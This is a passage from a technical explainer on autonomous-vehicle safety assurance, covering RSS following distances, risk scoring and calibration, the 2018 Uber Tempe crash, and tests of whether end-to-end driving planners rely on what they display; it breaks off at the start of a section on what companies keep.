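$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. (The paper's text assigns $a$ to the front car, but its formula applies it to the rear car.) The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

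Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during it and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s²:

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + 57.78 - 25 \approx 43.2 \text{ metres}$$

While the gap is longer than the safe distance set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rear car may accelerate or brake within its limits. Once the gap is too short, the car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at 4 m/s² or harder within half a second, according to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study. RSS also sets a sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) classes a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short, so driving alongside a vehicle in the next lane doesn't trigger the rule.

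Engineers can prove that a car will stay safe if it starts at a safe distance and always makes the proper response. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof also requires other road users to keep to certain constraints. If the car in front runs into a parked lorry, for example, it decelerates faster than the assumed limit of 8 m/s², and the guarantee no longer holds.

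The guarantee also depends on correct measurements. Suppose the rear car's software estimates the leader's speed as 22 m/s when it is really 20. The last term grows from 25 to 30.25 metres, and the required distance falls to about 37.9 metres. If the real gap is 40 metres, the check passes. But if the leader brakes as hard as the rule allows, the rear car needs 68.2 metres to stop and has only 65, so it hits the leader at about 5 m/s, although the rule is sound and the software calculated it correctly. An engineer who knows that the speed estimate can be wrong by 2 m/s should put the leader's lowest plausible speed into the formula. For an estimate of 20 m/s, that means using 18, which raises the required distance to 47.9 metres. The next section describes a real crash in which perception errors played a part.

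Braking limits can also be wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines how ice and slopes change the safe following distance. In the example above, if wet leaves cut the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the distance it needs rises from 43.2 to 62.4 metres. A company could assume the worst conditions everywhere, but according to the paper, people probably wouldn't want to use such a cautious vehicle. The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain into small regions, each with its own strict limits and its own proof. The vehicle has to recognise which region it is in, and engineers have to supply evidence that it can.

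### Sets of reachable positions

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment, given its current position and the limits on its movement. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 16 and 21.5 metres further along the road after one second, and between 24 and 46 metres after two. If the autonomous vehicle's planned path stays clear of every other road user's reachable set at every moment, no movement within those limits can cause a collision during the plan. RSS applies similar reasoning to two cars in one lane, where the rear car must be able to stop behind the nearest point at which the front car could come to rest.

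Suppose a child is standing 4 metres from the car's path, and the software assumes she can move at up to 3 m/s. After one second she could have moved up to 3 metres, so the car may pass. After two seconds she could have moved up to 6 metres, enough to reach the path, so a plan to pass then fails the check. An engineer could make the car less hesitant by lowering the assumed speed to 1.5 m/s, but then the guarantee would not cover a child who runs.

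Recorded drives strictly test these limits. If a single pedestrian leaves the set the software calculated for her, and her position was measured correctly, the limits are too narrow. A harder problem is that the software calculates sets only for road users it has detected. Designers can add imaginary road users behind parked vans and blind corners, but the vehicle then drives more slowly.

### Models that combine likelihood with severity

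A reachable set doesn't distinguish a child chasing a ball from an adult waiting at a bus stop. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that time to collision and RSS can't reproduce human risk assessment because neither accounts for how road users interact. They add that human drivers often break the RSS distances, so a car that always keeps them may drive too cautiously. They treat risk as a combination of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident and how severe that accident would be.

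The Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment (SINADRA) framework takes in road layout, weather, lighting, traffic rules and the interactions between road users. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

Suppose a small network gives pedestrians at the kerb a 30% chance of stepping out when they face the road and a 2% chance when they face away. If the perception software is 60% sure that a pedestrian is facing the road, the chance of that pedestrian stepping out is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188, or about 19%. An engineer can read each of these figures and dispute it by counting pedestrians in recorded drives. However, the engineer can't tell from the network alone that it omits a relevant variable, such as the presence of an ice-cream van across the street.

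Schneider and colleagues report a proof of concept and a software tool, but their overview gives no figures for how well SINADRA predicts danger. They also accept that engineers may be unable to build such AI-based models to the strictest safety standards, and keep a simpler protective layer underneath.

Engineers should log likelihood and severity separately, because multiplying them can give very different risks the same score. A 1-in-100 chance of a scraped bumper (severity 1) and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death (severity 100) both score 0.01. *Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles* (Chia, 2025) instead produces a single Predicted Risk Number, which combines the danger visible to the camera with the vehicle's control actions. Chia tested it in real traffic among cars and pedestrians. A single number is convenient for mapping dangerous spots along a route, but when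 it rises, an engineer has to check its components to learn whether the street became more dangerous or the car responded badly.

### Learning risk separately from progress

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards. A designer usually combines speed, progress and crashes into one reward, so a low score for an action might mean that it is dangerous or only slow. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with SafeDQN, a system that estimates risk separately. The experiment is small by today's standards, but it shows the benefit of a separate estimate clearly.

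For each action $a$ in situation $s$, such as changing lane or aiming for a certain speed, SafeDQN estimates a utility $Q(s,a)$, the future reward it expects, and a risk $Q_C(s,a)$, the future cost of collisions. It then prefers the action with the highest value of

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda Q_C(s,a)$$

During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises while collisions exceed a set limit and falls when they are below it. (The paper prints a plus sign in this formula, but its costs are positive and it subtracts them elsewhere.)

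The researchers tested SafeDQN in six simulated scenarios. It had no crashes in five of them and crashed in 18% of runs in the sixth, ordinary motorway driving. PPO, a standard learning method, crashed in between 2% and 20% of runs depending on the scenario. However, each evaluation had only 100 runs, and by the formula in the previous section, 100 runs without a crash support only a claim that the crash rate is below about 3%. The researchers also filtered out the versions with higher crash rates before reporting results, which weakens the evidence further. SafeDQN gave up performance for some of its safety. On the motorway merge it earned 5 points on average, when reaching the goal was worth 100, which suggests that it seldom completed the merge.

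Because the risk estimate was separate, Schmidt and colleagues could test it directly. They measured what share of the actions that led straight to a crash had been rated high-risk by the system (recall), and what share of the high-risk ratings were followed by a crash (precision).

| Scenario | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 |
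| Motorway merge | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Motorway driving | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Motorway split | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In motorway driving, nearly four in five high-risk ratings were false alarms. A single combined score would have hidden this. The good figures warrant some caution, because the researchers calculated them on experience stored during training and counted only crashes immediately after the action. They show that the system recognised imminent crashes in familiar situations, but they do not show that it could warn of a crash several seconds ahead. The researchers also found that both estimates were rather sensitive to small changes in the input.

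### Explaining a risk score to people

Omeiza studied what kinds of explanation help people understand a self-driving car. He recruited 101 participants online in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine that they were passengers as they looked at sequences of captioned drawings. The captions appeared to come from the car, but Omeiza wrote them by hand from a template. Each participant saw one type of caption and then took a 30-question quiz without captions.

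| Type of explanation | What it tells the passenger | Average quiz score | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | The reason for the action | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | The reason against the alternative | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | The result of a different action | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | The action alone | 16.1 | 2.83 |

People understood the car best when it explained why it had not done something else, but they gave higher ratings to plain "why" explanations. Understanding the car didn't make them trust it more, and on most measures their trust declined. This gives people assembling safety evidence a good reason not to treat passengers' approval of an explanation as a sign that they have understood it.

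The thesis also presents software that explains collision risk. Omeiza trained decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which combine many such trees. Their inputs included time to collision, the looming measurements, speeds and distances. The data came from the first 300 scenes, roughly two hours of driving, of a public dataset that Lyft recorded with 20 vehicles. One algorithm follows the path through a tree that led to a prediction and turns the conditions along it into a sentence. Another finds the nearest path with a different result and describes what would have to change to reach that result.

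For one scene, the algorithm attributed a risk of 0.4922 partly to the other vehicle's speed being below 5.2209 m/s and a looming value called "beta6" being between 0 and 16.0179 radians per second. It also predicted that the risk would fall below 0.3 if the other vehicle drove faster than 6.794 m/s. When Omeiza set that speed to 7 m/s, the model's predicted risk fell to 0.2614. Engineers could repeat this useful test of the explanation against the model. However, the explanation is incomplete because the algorithm derives it from one representative tree, while the prediction comes from the whole forest.

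The random forest's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for predictions one second ahead and 0.82 for five seconds. But "high risk" in this experiment meant only that the other road user would be less than 10 metres away at the predicted time. The car that brakes smoothly behind the van is 9 metres away from it after three seconds, so its safe stop would be labelled high risk in the training data. The scores therefore measure how well the model predicts closeness and give little evidence of how well it predicts crashes.

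Omeiza suggests that developers could use these explanations to debug risk models, but no developer did so in the experiment. He checked the explanations by comparing them with those of SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. A later laboratory study with 39 people measured how safe passengers felt. Some of his robotics colleagues took part, but the study did not test whether they could use the explanations to find faults. The SAX project's 2020 claim that such explanations help developers to assure safety therefore remained untested.

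### Describing the risk in words, or pointing to it

Vision-language models can describe a danger without calculating a distance or a speed. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one to identify the dangerous object in a two-second clip, explain why it is dangerous, suggest an action, and draw a box around the object. An engineer can use the box to check whether the description refers to the right object.

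The researchers scored each of the model's boxes by dividing the area it shared with the human annotator's box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 100%. UniDrive averaged 61.2%, compared with 50.3% for the best earlier model they tested, but scored only 31.0% on small objects. Its average fell to 56.1% at night and 57.5% in rain. On a dataset it had not trained on, it correctly answered 75.3% of questions about road scenes, but only 63.6% of those that required reasoning about the situation, such as why the car ahead was braking.

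These averages hide a serious kind of mistake. In one clip, a pedestrian was walking in the car's lane, and the annotator advised braking and yielding. UniDrive instead drew its box around a large parked vehicle and advised moving slightly and passing it. The description was plausible, and the vehicle was real. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model tends to choose large, near or moving objects over those that matter most to the car's path. They sensibly suggest adding explicit measures such as time to collision and reachable sets, either of which would give more weight to the pedestrian.

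Twenty-five licensed drivers compared UniDrive's explanations with an older model's and chose UniDrive's as more trustworthy 82% of the time. As in Omeiza's study, their preference isn't evidence of safety. UniDrive also doesn't drive the car, so its explanations can't show why a separate planner acted as it did.

In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare each video frame with phrases such as "a hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". If the hazard phrase matched better by a set margin, the system raised an alert. The system needs no list of possible objects, so in principle it can react to a deer or a falling mattress that nobody trained it to detect.

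The results depended heavily on the type of hazard. The system's alerts overlapped with the real hazard periods by 67% for low visibility, 53% for animals, 23% for debris on the road and 4% for emergency scenes. The researchers attribute the last figure partly to CLIP processing one frame at a time, which prevents it from detecting a flashing light. The most sensitive combination of phrases raised alerts in 99% of clips with a hazard, but also in 66% of clips of normal driving. A stricter combination raised alerts in 92% of hazard clips and 30% of normal ones.

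Replacing "road work ahead" with "construction zone", and changing the phrase for normal driving to match, also lowered the overall score for roadworks by 45.7%. Anyone who uses such a system in a safety case must therefore treat the phrases as part of the software and repeat the tests whenever someone edits a phrase.

### How to check a risk score

A risk score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. When a system reports a 10% risk, the event should follow about 10% of the time. Many scores aren't meant to be probabilities. Omeiza's 0.4922 comes from a model of distance, so it doesn't mean a 49% chance of a crash. Greer and colleagues' alert thresholds run from −0.87 for debris to 5.76 for roadworks. Engineers can use such scores to rank situations, but they must convert them to probabilities before using them to claim how often something will happen.

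Suppose a system estimates the chance that the car will need emergency braking in the next three seconds. Engineers collect 11,100 independent moments and group them by estimated chance.

| Predicted risk | Moments | Events predicted | Events observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 160 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 65 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| Total | 11,100 | 250 | 250 | 2.3% |

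The totals match exactly, but the system is badly calibrated because it underestimates the danger in quiet moments and overestimates it in tense ones. The engineers could correct this by reporting 25% whenever the system produces 50%, and then test the correction on new data.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A system that reported a 2.3% risk at every moment would be calibrated on these data but wouldn't distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones. Engineers therefore also have to count missed hazards. If the car in this example slows down only when the predicted risk is at least 10%, it responds before 90 of the 250 events and misses the other 160 (64%).

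Engineers have to count missed hazards using a source other than the vehicle's own object list, such as human labels or a separate sensor. A cyclist the software never detected has no risk score, so a count based on that list would leave her out. The vehicle's reactions can also make an accurate risk score look too high, because a car that slows down whenever its score is high will prevent many of the events it predicted. Engineers can avoid this by running the system in the background while a human or another planner drives, or by simulating what would have happened if the car had not reacted.

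A risk score can look accurate overall and still be wrong in conditions that are rare in the data. Suppose that when a score reports a 10% risk, the event follows 10% of the time by day but 25% of the time at night. If only 5% of the data come from night driving, the overall rate is 10.75%, and the score appears almost perfect. Engineers therefore need a separate table for each important condition in the operational design domain. If a company can't collect enough night-time events to check the score, its safety claim shouldn't rely on that score at night. Engineers should also set alert thresholds on one set of drives and test them on another. Greer and colleagues appear to have chosen their thresholds using the same clips on which they report results, so their figures probably look somewhat better than they should. The same checks apply to risk signals read from a model's hidden activations,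 which a later section covers.

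## Showing what the vehicle perceives, predicts and plans

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV running driving software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software logged the objects it detected, the path it predicted for each one and the actions it planned. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used this log to work out why the car had not braked.

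### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a goal. For example, the software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It predicted an object's path from its goal and previous positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as standing still.

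The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the next lane | None |
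| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never predicted that Herzberg would walk across the road, because each time it relabelled her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her crossing. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it had only 0.1 seconds of history for the object it had just labelled a bicycle. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 centimetres in that time, which is little evidence against the assumption that a bicycle will follow its lane.

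Correctly labelling her as a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross. The software had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing there only if it kept the pedestrian label long enough to use her measured speed.

The software then delayed its response by another second, as designed. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second to allow time to rule out a false alarm and for the human operator to take over. If it still could not avoid the crash after that second, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

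The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22.2 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it needed to brake at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.2} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This deceleration is above Uber's limit but below the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police judged the car could reach on that road. If the car had immediately begun braking, building up to 7 m/s² at the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39.

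Most of the failure had already occurred in perception, though. Under the limits in force that night, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, out of the car's path.

### Why the log did not prevent the crash

Nobody was reading this information while the car was driving. The operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement along it, and the software gave no alert when it began withholding braking. The operator was also streaming a television programme on her phone. NTSB's investigation summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives her inattention as the probable cause and failures at Uber as contributing factors.

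Uber could have looked for these faults before the crash. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from a crosswalk. An engineer with logs from those drives could have searched for objects whose labels kept changing, or compared each predicted path with where the object was a second later. Either search would probably have found errors. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the fatal trip, because every part was working as designed.

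Uber also switched off the SUV's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. This was a simpler protection that could be useful without readable forecasts. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that, with its system on, the SUV would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real figures might be worse.

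Uber then changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when the label changes, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through the new version. The company said the software correctly labelled Herzberg when she was 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the changes address the known fault, and Uber could run the test only because it had kept the data. But Uber's engineers knew the scene in advance, and the new version included other changes, so the replay can't show how often the software would fail with other pedestrians.

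Finding a fault can also depend on the kind of record. METRO Magazine published an image of the playback with coloured lines marking the centres of the lanes and the path of the car. An engineer studying such an image could miss the main fault, because a single frame doesn't show which earlier positions the software has discarded. The NTSB found the fault in the sequence of labels and predictions.

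### How end-to-end models keep readable outputs

Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded an object's history, so investigators could identify it and Uber could remove it. In an end-to-end model, training sets the links between perception, forecasts and plans, and engineers can read the intermediate results only if the model's designers add outputs for those results.

The best-known attempt is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, trained as one network with a separate stage for each driving task. The stages exchange queries. A query is a list of numbers that stands for one thing, such as a car or a lane line. The network fills it in through attention, which gives every part of the input a weight and adds the parts together in proportion. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *UniAD plenary talk slides* set out the chain:

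1. The network combines the camera images into a grid of features laid out as a bird's-eye view.
2. A tracking stage keeps one query for each road user and updates it from frame to frame.
3. A mapping stage creates queries for lanes, dividers and the drivable area.
4. A forecasting stage relates the road users to one another and to the map, and predicts their paths.
5. An occupancy stage predicts which cells of the grid each road user will fill at each future moment.
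6. The planner starts from a query for the car itself, gathers information from the bird's-eye view, and produces waypoints.

In Tempe, a change of label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" erased the object's history. Because the tracking query carries over between frames, the same change would not automatically do so here. The forecast could still be wrong for other reasons.

An engineer can decode the queries into boxes, lane lines and paths and draw them on a screen, but the next stage receives the queries, not the drawing. A query for a van might contain information about its open rear doors that the drawn box omits. The decoder might also draw the box in the wrong place even though the query is good enough for planning.

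Some stages are also linked more strongly than others. UniAD's planner takes its information from the bird's-eye features and uses the predicted occupancy only later, to move the finished path away from occupied cells. *PPAD* (2023), which proposes a competing model, criticises UniAD for having no explicit interaction with its occupancy grid.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grids with vectors. The model represents a lane boundary as a series of points and a road user as an object with a forecast path. This takes less computation than filling in a grid and keeps each road user separate. The vectors also constrain the plan during training, which penalises the model if its planned path comes too close to another road user or crosses a road boundary. These penalties discourage such paths, but after training no rule prevents the model from planning a path across a boundary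 that the display shows correctly.

DriveTransformer drops the fixed order of stages. Its queries for road users, map elements and the plan exchange information in parallel. *DriveMamba* (2026), another competing design, argues that this treats all relations alike, regardless of which road users matter most to the car, and that the computation grows with the square of the number of queries. The parallel design also makes it harder for a safety engineer to trace how information about the van reaches the plan. In a strict chain she can look for the point where that information enters the planner, but in DriveTransformer it can reach the plan directly or through any of the other queries.

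Some of these outputs are also less accurate than those of single-task methods. *SparseDrive* (2024), which describes a model of the same family, reports that the model still falls behind such methods at some tasks, such as mapping the road during driving. An engineer who cites such a map in a safety case should therefore report its accuracy rather than assume it matches that of the best specialised software.

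### Planners that score paths on a visible map

Some planners have to use the map they display, because they choose a path by scoring it against that map. *Driving in the Occupancy World* (2024) names P3 and ST-P3 as examples. Both learn to predict which places other road users will occupy, and give worse scores to paths through those places.

Another model, MP3, extends such a map into the future. According to *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2024), MP3 predicts velocities for each occupied cell, then updates the grid step by step using the likelihood of movement from neighbouring cells. If a cell has an 80% chance of containing a cyclist, and a cyclist there has a 70% chance of moving one cell forward, that movement adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the forward cell's chance of being occupied at the next step.

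Suppose that the light is green and a van has broken down 30 metres ahead. A simple planner might give each candidate path $\tau$ the cost

$$C(\tau) = w\,O(\tau) + L(\tau) + D(\tau)$$

Here $O$ is the highest probability of occupancy along the path, $L$ is a penalty for leaving the lane, $D$ is a penalty for delay, and $w$ is the weight on occupancy. With $w = 100$, the planner stops:

| Candidate path | Occupancy $O$ | Lane penalty $L$ | Delay penalty $D$ | Total cost |
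|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Pass on the left | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Carry on | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

An engineer can recalculate every total. She can also delete the van from the map and confirm that the planner now selects carrying on. Without the van, the occupancy for carrying on falls to about 0.01 and its cost falls to 1.

The map doesn't show whether the weights are sensible. If $w$ were 5, the map would look the same, but the costs would be 5.05 for stopping, 4.9 for carrying on and 4.5 for passing, so the car would pass the van despite a 10% chance that something occupied its path. The planner also can't choose a safe path that it didn't generate.

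Designers can leave a term out of a planner's objective altogether. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear example in UniAD's final step, which moves the path away from occupied cells. This step reduced the average rate of collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the rate at which the path hit the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%. The step used the displayed occupancy as intended, but it made the plans worse overall because it had no term for the edge of the road.

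### Models that must pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck forces a model to express its input as scores for named concepts before it chooses an action. One part of the network might reduce the camera images to "vehicle stopped ahead: 0.95", "red light: 0.02" and "pedestrian near path: 0.10", and a second part would plan from these scores alone. Planning from a list of objects works on a similar principle. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes PlanT as a model that uses object-level representations to make its planning explainable.

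Concept bottlenecks are useful because an engineer can change a concept's score and see the effect. If she sets "vehicle stopped ahead" to zero and the car still brakes, something else the planner receives must be the cause. She also needs to check whether the planner receives the original image features, because it could then bypass the concepts, and the bottleneck would provide very little evidence about its decisions.

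Information can also leak through the scores. Suppose the designers forgot to include a concept for a school bus's stop arm. Training still rewards the model for stopping at buses, so the network may learn to give a stop arm a "red light" score of 0.97 and an ordinary red light a score of 0.90. The second part can learn to treat the two scores differently, but an engineer would read both as a red light.

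Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the planner will expose some of this. If the driving gets much worse, the planner was relying on information in the scores beyond whether each concept is present. Designers could keep the rounding permanently, but then the planner can't distinguish a low-confidence pedestrian detection from a high-confidence one. A longer list of concepts would help, but someone must label examples of each, and rare hazards are the most likely to be missing from the list.

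### When the planner bypasses the display

Hu, Yang and colleagues (CVPR 2023) designed UniAD to pass knowledge from perception and prediction to the planner so that it could make safe decisions. If this transfer fails, the display of what the vehicle perceives and predicts is still readable, but it does not faithfully show what the plan is based on. The planner may be relying on something else, such as the car's own speed.

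Li and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. In one test, they gave the VAD model blank camera images but left its information about the car's own motion intact. In another, they kept the images and halved the speed it received. Path error is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions over the next three seconds.

| Input to VAD | Detection score (out of 100) | Map score (out of 100) | Path error | Collisions with road users | Collisions with kerbs |
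|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0 | 0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

When the images were blank, the detection and map outputs failed completely, yet the planned path was on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. Halving the speed input left the displayed scene as accurate as before but increased the path error more than eightfold.

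Li and colleagues then tested how well a model could perform without cameras. An earlier model, AD-MLP, had matched the best results using the car's past path and current motion. They considered the past path a questionable input because a human driver had produced it, so they removed it. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". Its average path error was 0.35 metres and its collision rate was 0.37%, about the same as VAD's.

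One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. Another is that the tests were open-loop, meaning that the recorded human controls the car and the model's output has no effect. If the human has begun to brake for a van, the car's speed and acceleration already reflect that decision, so a model can predict a stop without detecting the van. In a closed-loop test, the model's own earlier actions determine the car's speed, so there is no human reaction to copy.

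Blank images changed VAD's average path little, but they raised its collision rate three seconds ahead from 0.67% to 1.21%. Li and colleagues' statement that planning was largely unaffected is therefore fair only for the average path. The images evidently mattered in a small share of scenes, which are the ones a safety case is about. Ego-MLP's rate of hitting kerbs, 2.93%, was also higher than VAD's.

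Another of their experiments supports this. When they added a mapping task to a simple planner that had no information about the car's speed, its average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate during turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Perception helped in turns, but the average concealed this because only 13% of the scenes involved them.

These 2023 results show that a good open-loop score is poor evidence that a planner uses what it perceives. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that UniAD had no closed-loop validation, and *SparseDrive* listed open-loop evaluation among its limitations. The 2023 results concern particular trained models on one dataset, so they do not establish that newer models plan without using what they display. Anyone who relies on a display today should run an equivalent test on the model that will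 be in the vehicle.

### Deleting or moving one road user

Testers learn more by altering a single road user in the intermediate output and checking whether the plan changes than by blanking every camera, which is a crude test.

An engineer starts with a recorded scene in which one road user should affect the plan, such as the broken-down van with the light on green. She runs the model unchanged and saves the planned waypoints. Next she finds how the planner receives information about the van. In a modular stack this is normally through an entry in the object list. In UniAD or VAD it is through a query, so erasing the van's box from the screen would not change the plan. She removes that entry or query, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the planner again.

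If $w_i$ is the original position at step $i$, $w_i'$ is the new one and $\Phi$ is the number of steps, the average change in the plan is

$$E = \frac{1}{\Phi}\sum_{i=1}^{\Phi} \lVert w_i - w_i' \rVert$$

Suppose the original waypoints are 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 metres ahead, and removing the van changes them to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres. The differences are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 metres, so $E$ is 11 metres.

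For comparison, the engineer should also delete road users that ought not to matter, such as a car parked behind her own, and measure how far the plan moves. The 11-metre change is a clear response if these deletions typically move the plan by 0.2 metres, but if they move it by 8 metres, the model is probably reacting to the editing itself. She should set the threshold for a clear response before she looks at the results.

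Moving the van is a stricter test than deleting it. If she moves it 5 metres closer, the car should stop about 5 metres earlier, and if she moves it into a side street, the car should drive on. A planner that brakes whenever any van is present could pass the deletion test but fail both of these tests.

The engineer should then also remove the van from every camera frame the model uses and compare the two results.

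| Plan changes when she edits the intermediate output | Plan changes when she edits the images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The planner uses the displayed van |
| No | Yes | Information about the van reaches the planner by another route |
| Yes | No | The edited images still contain traces of the van, or the tracker has kept it from earlier frames |
| No | No | The plan does not depend on the van, or something else is enough to produce it |

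The last row needs careful interpretation. If the light had been red, the car might have stopped because of the van or the light, and it would still stop if she deleted only the van. To learn that each was sufficient, she would have to delete the van and turn the light green, first separately and then together.

One scene establishes very little, so she needs to repeat the test with different road users, speeds, weather and light across the operational design domain. By the earlier counting rule, she needs 299 such scenes without a failure to claim that the planner responds to at least 99% of relevant road users. She should also repeat a sample in closed loop, because a planner may respond too weakly at first but correct itself as the van gets nearer.

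Testing whether a displayed prediction affects the plan would not have exposed the main fault in the Tempe crash, which was that the prediction was wrong. Uber's planner reacted to the predicted path, and the software registered an emergency once that path put Herzberg in the car's lane. Evidence from a display therefore needs both a comparison of the displayed information with what happens on the road and a test of whether that information affects the plan.

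### Attention and saliency maps

Many papers on driving models include pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. These pictures are easy to produce and need no extra outputs, but they are weaker evidence than a deletion test.

A saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Mathematically, it is the size of the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_j$ of the output $y$, such as the braking force, with respect to pixel $x_j$. The trouble is that a tiny change can have no effect even when the object is essential. Take a model that brakes according to

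$$y = \min(1,\; v + r)$$

where $v$ is the strength of evidence for a van and $r$ for a red light. If both equal 1, their sum is 2 and the braking is at its maximum of 1. Reducing either slightly makes no difference, so both derivatives are zero. The saliency map would be blank over the van and the light, although they are the only reasons the car is braking.

An attention map shows the weights that a network uses when it combines information. A part of the image with a high weight can still contribute nothing. For example, if the network gives a van a weight of 0.9 but the value it passes on is 0, the van contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0. A cyclist with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the cyclist determines the result even though the van is much brighter on the map. Real models also have many layers, which mix information from different parts of the image before later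 layers weigh it again.

The maps are useful for deciding what to test. Li and colleagues compared maps of the internal features in two versions of their simple planner. Activity was concentrated on the road ahead in the version that didn't receive the car's own speed, but around the car, and often behind it, in the version that did. The researchers suspected that the version given the speed had learned almost nothing useful from the camera images. The maps alone couldn't settle this, but they give an engineer good reason to blank the cameras and measure what happens.

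### What companies keep

Companies have chosen different readable outputs, and these differ in whether anything on board depends on them.

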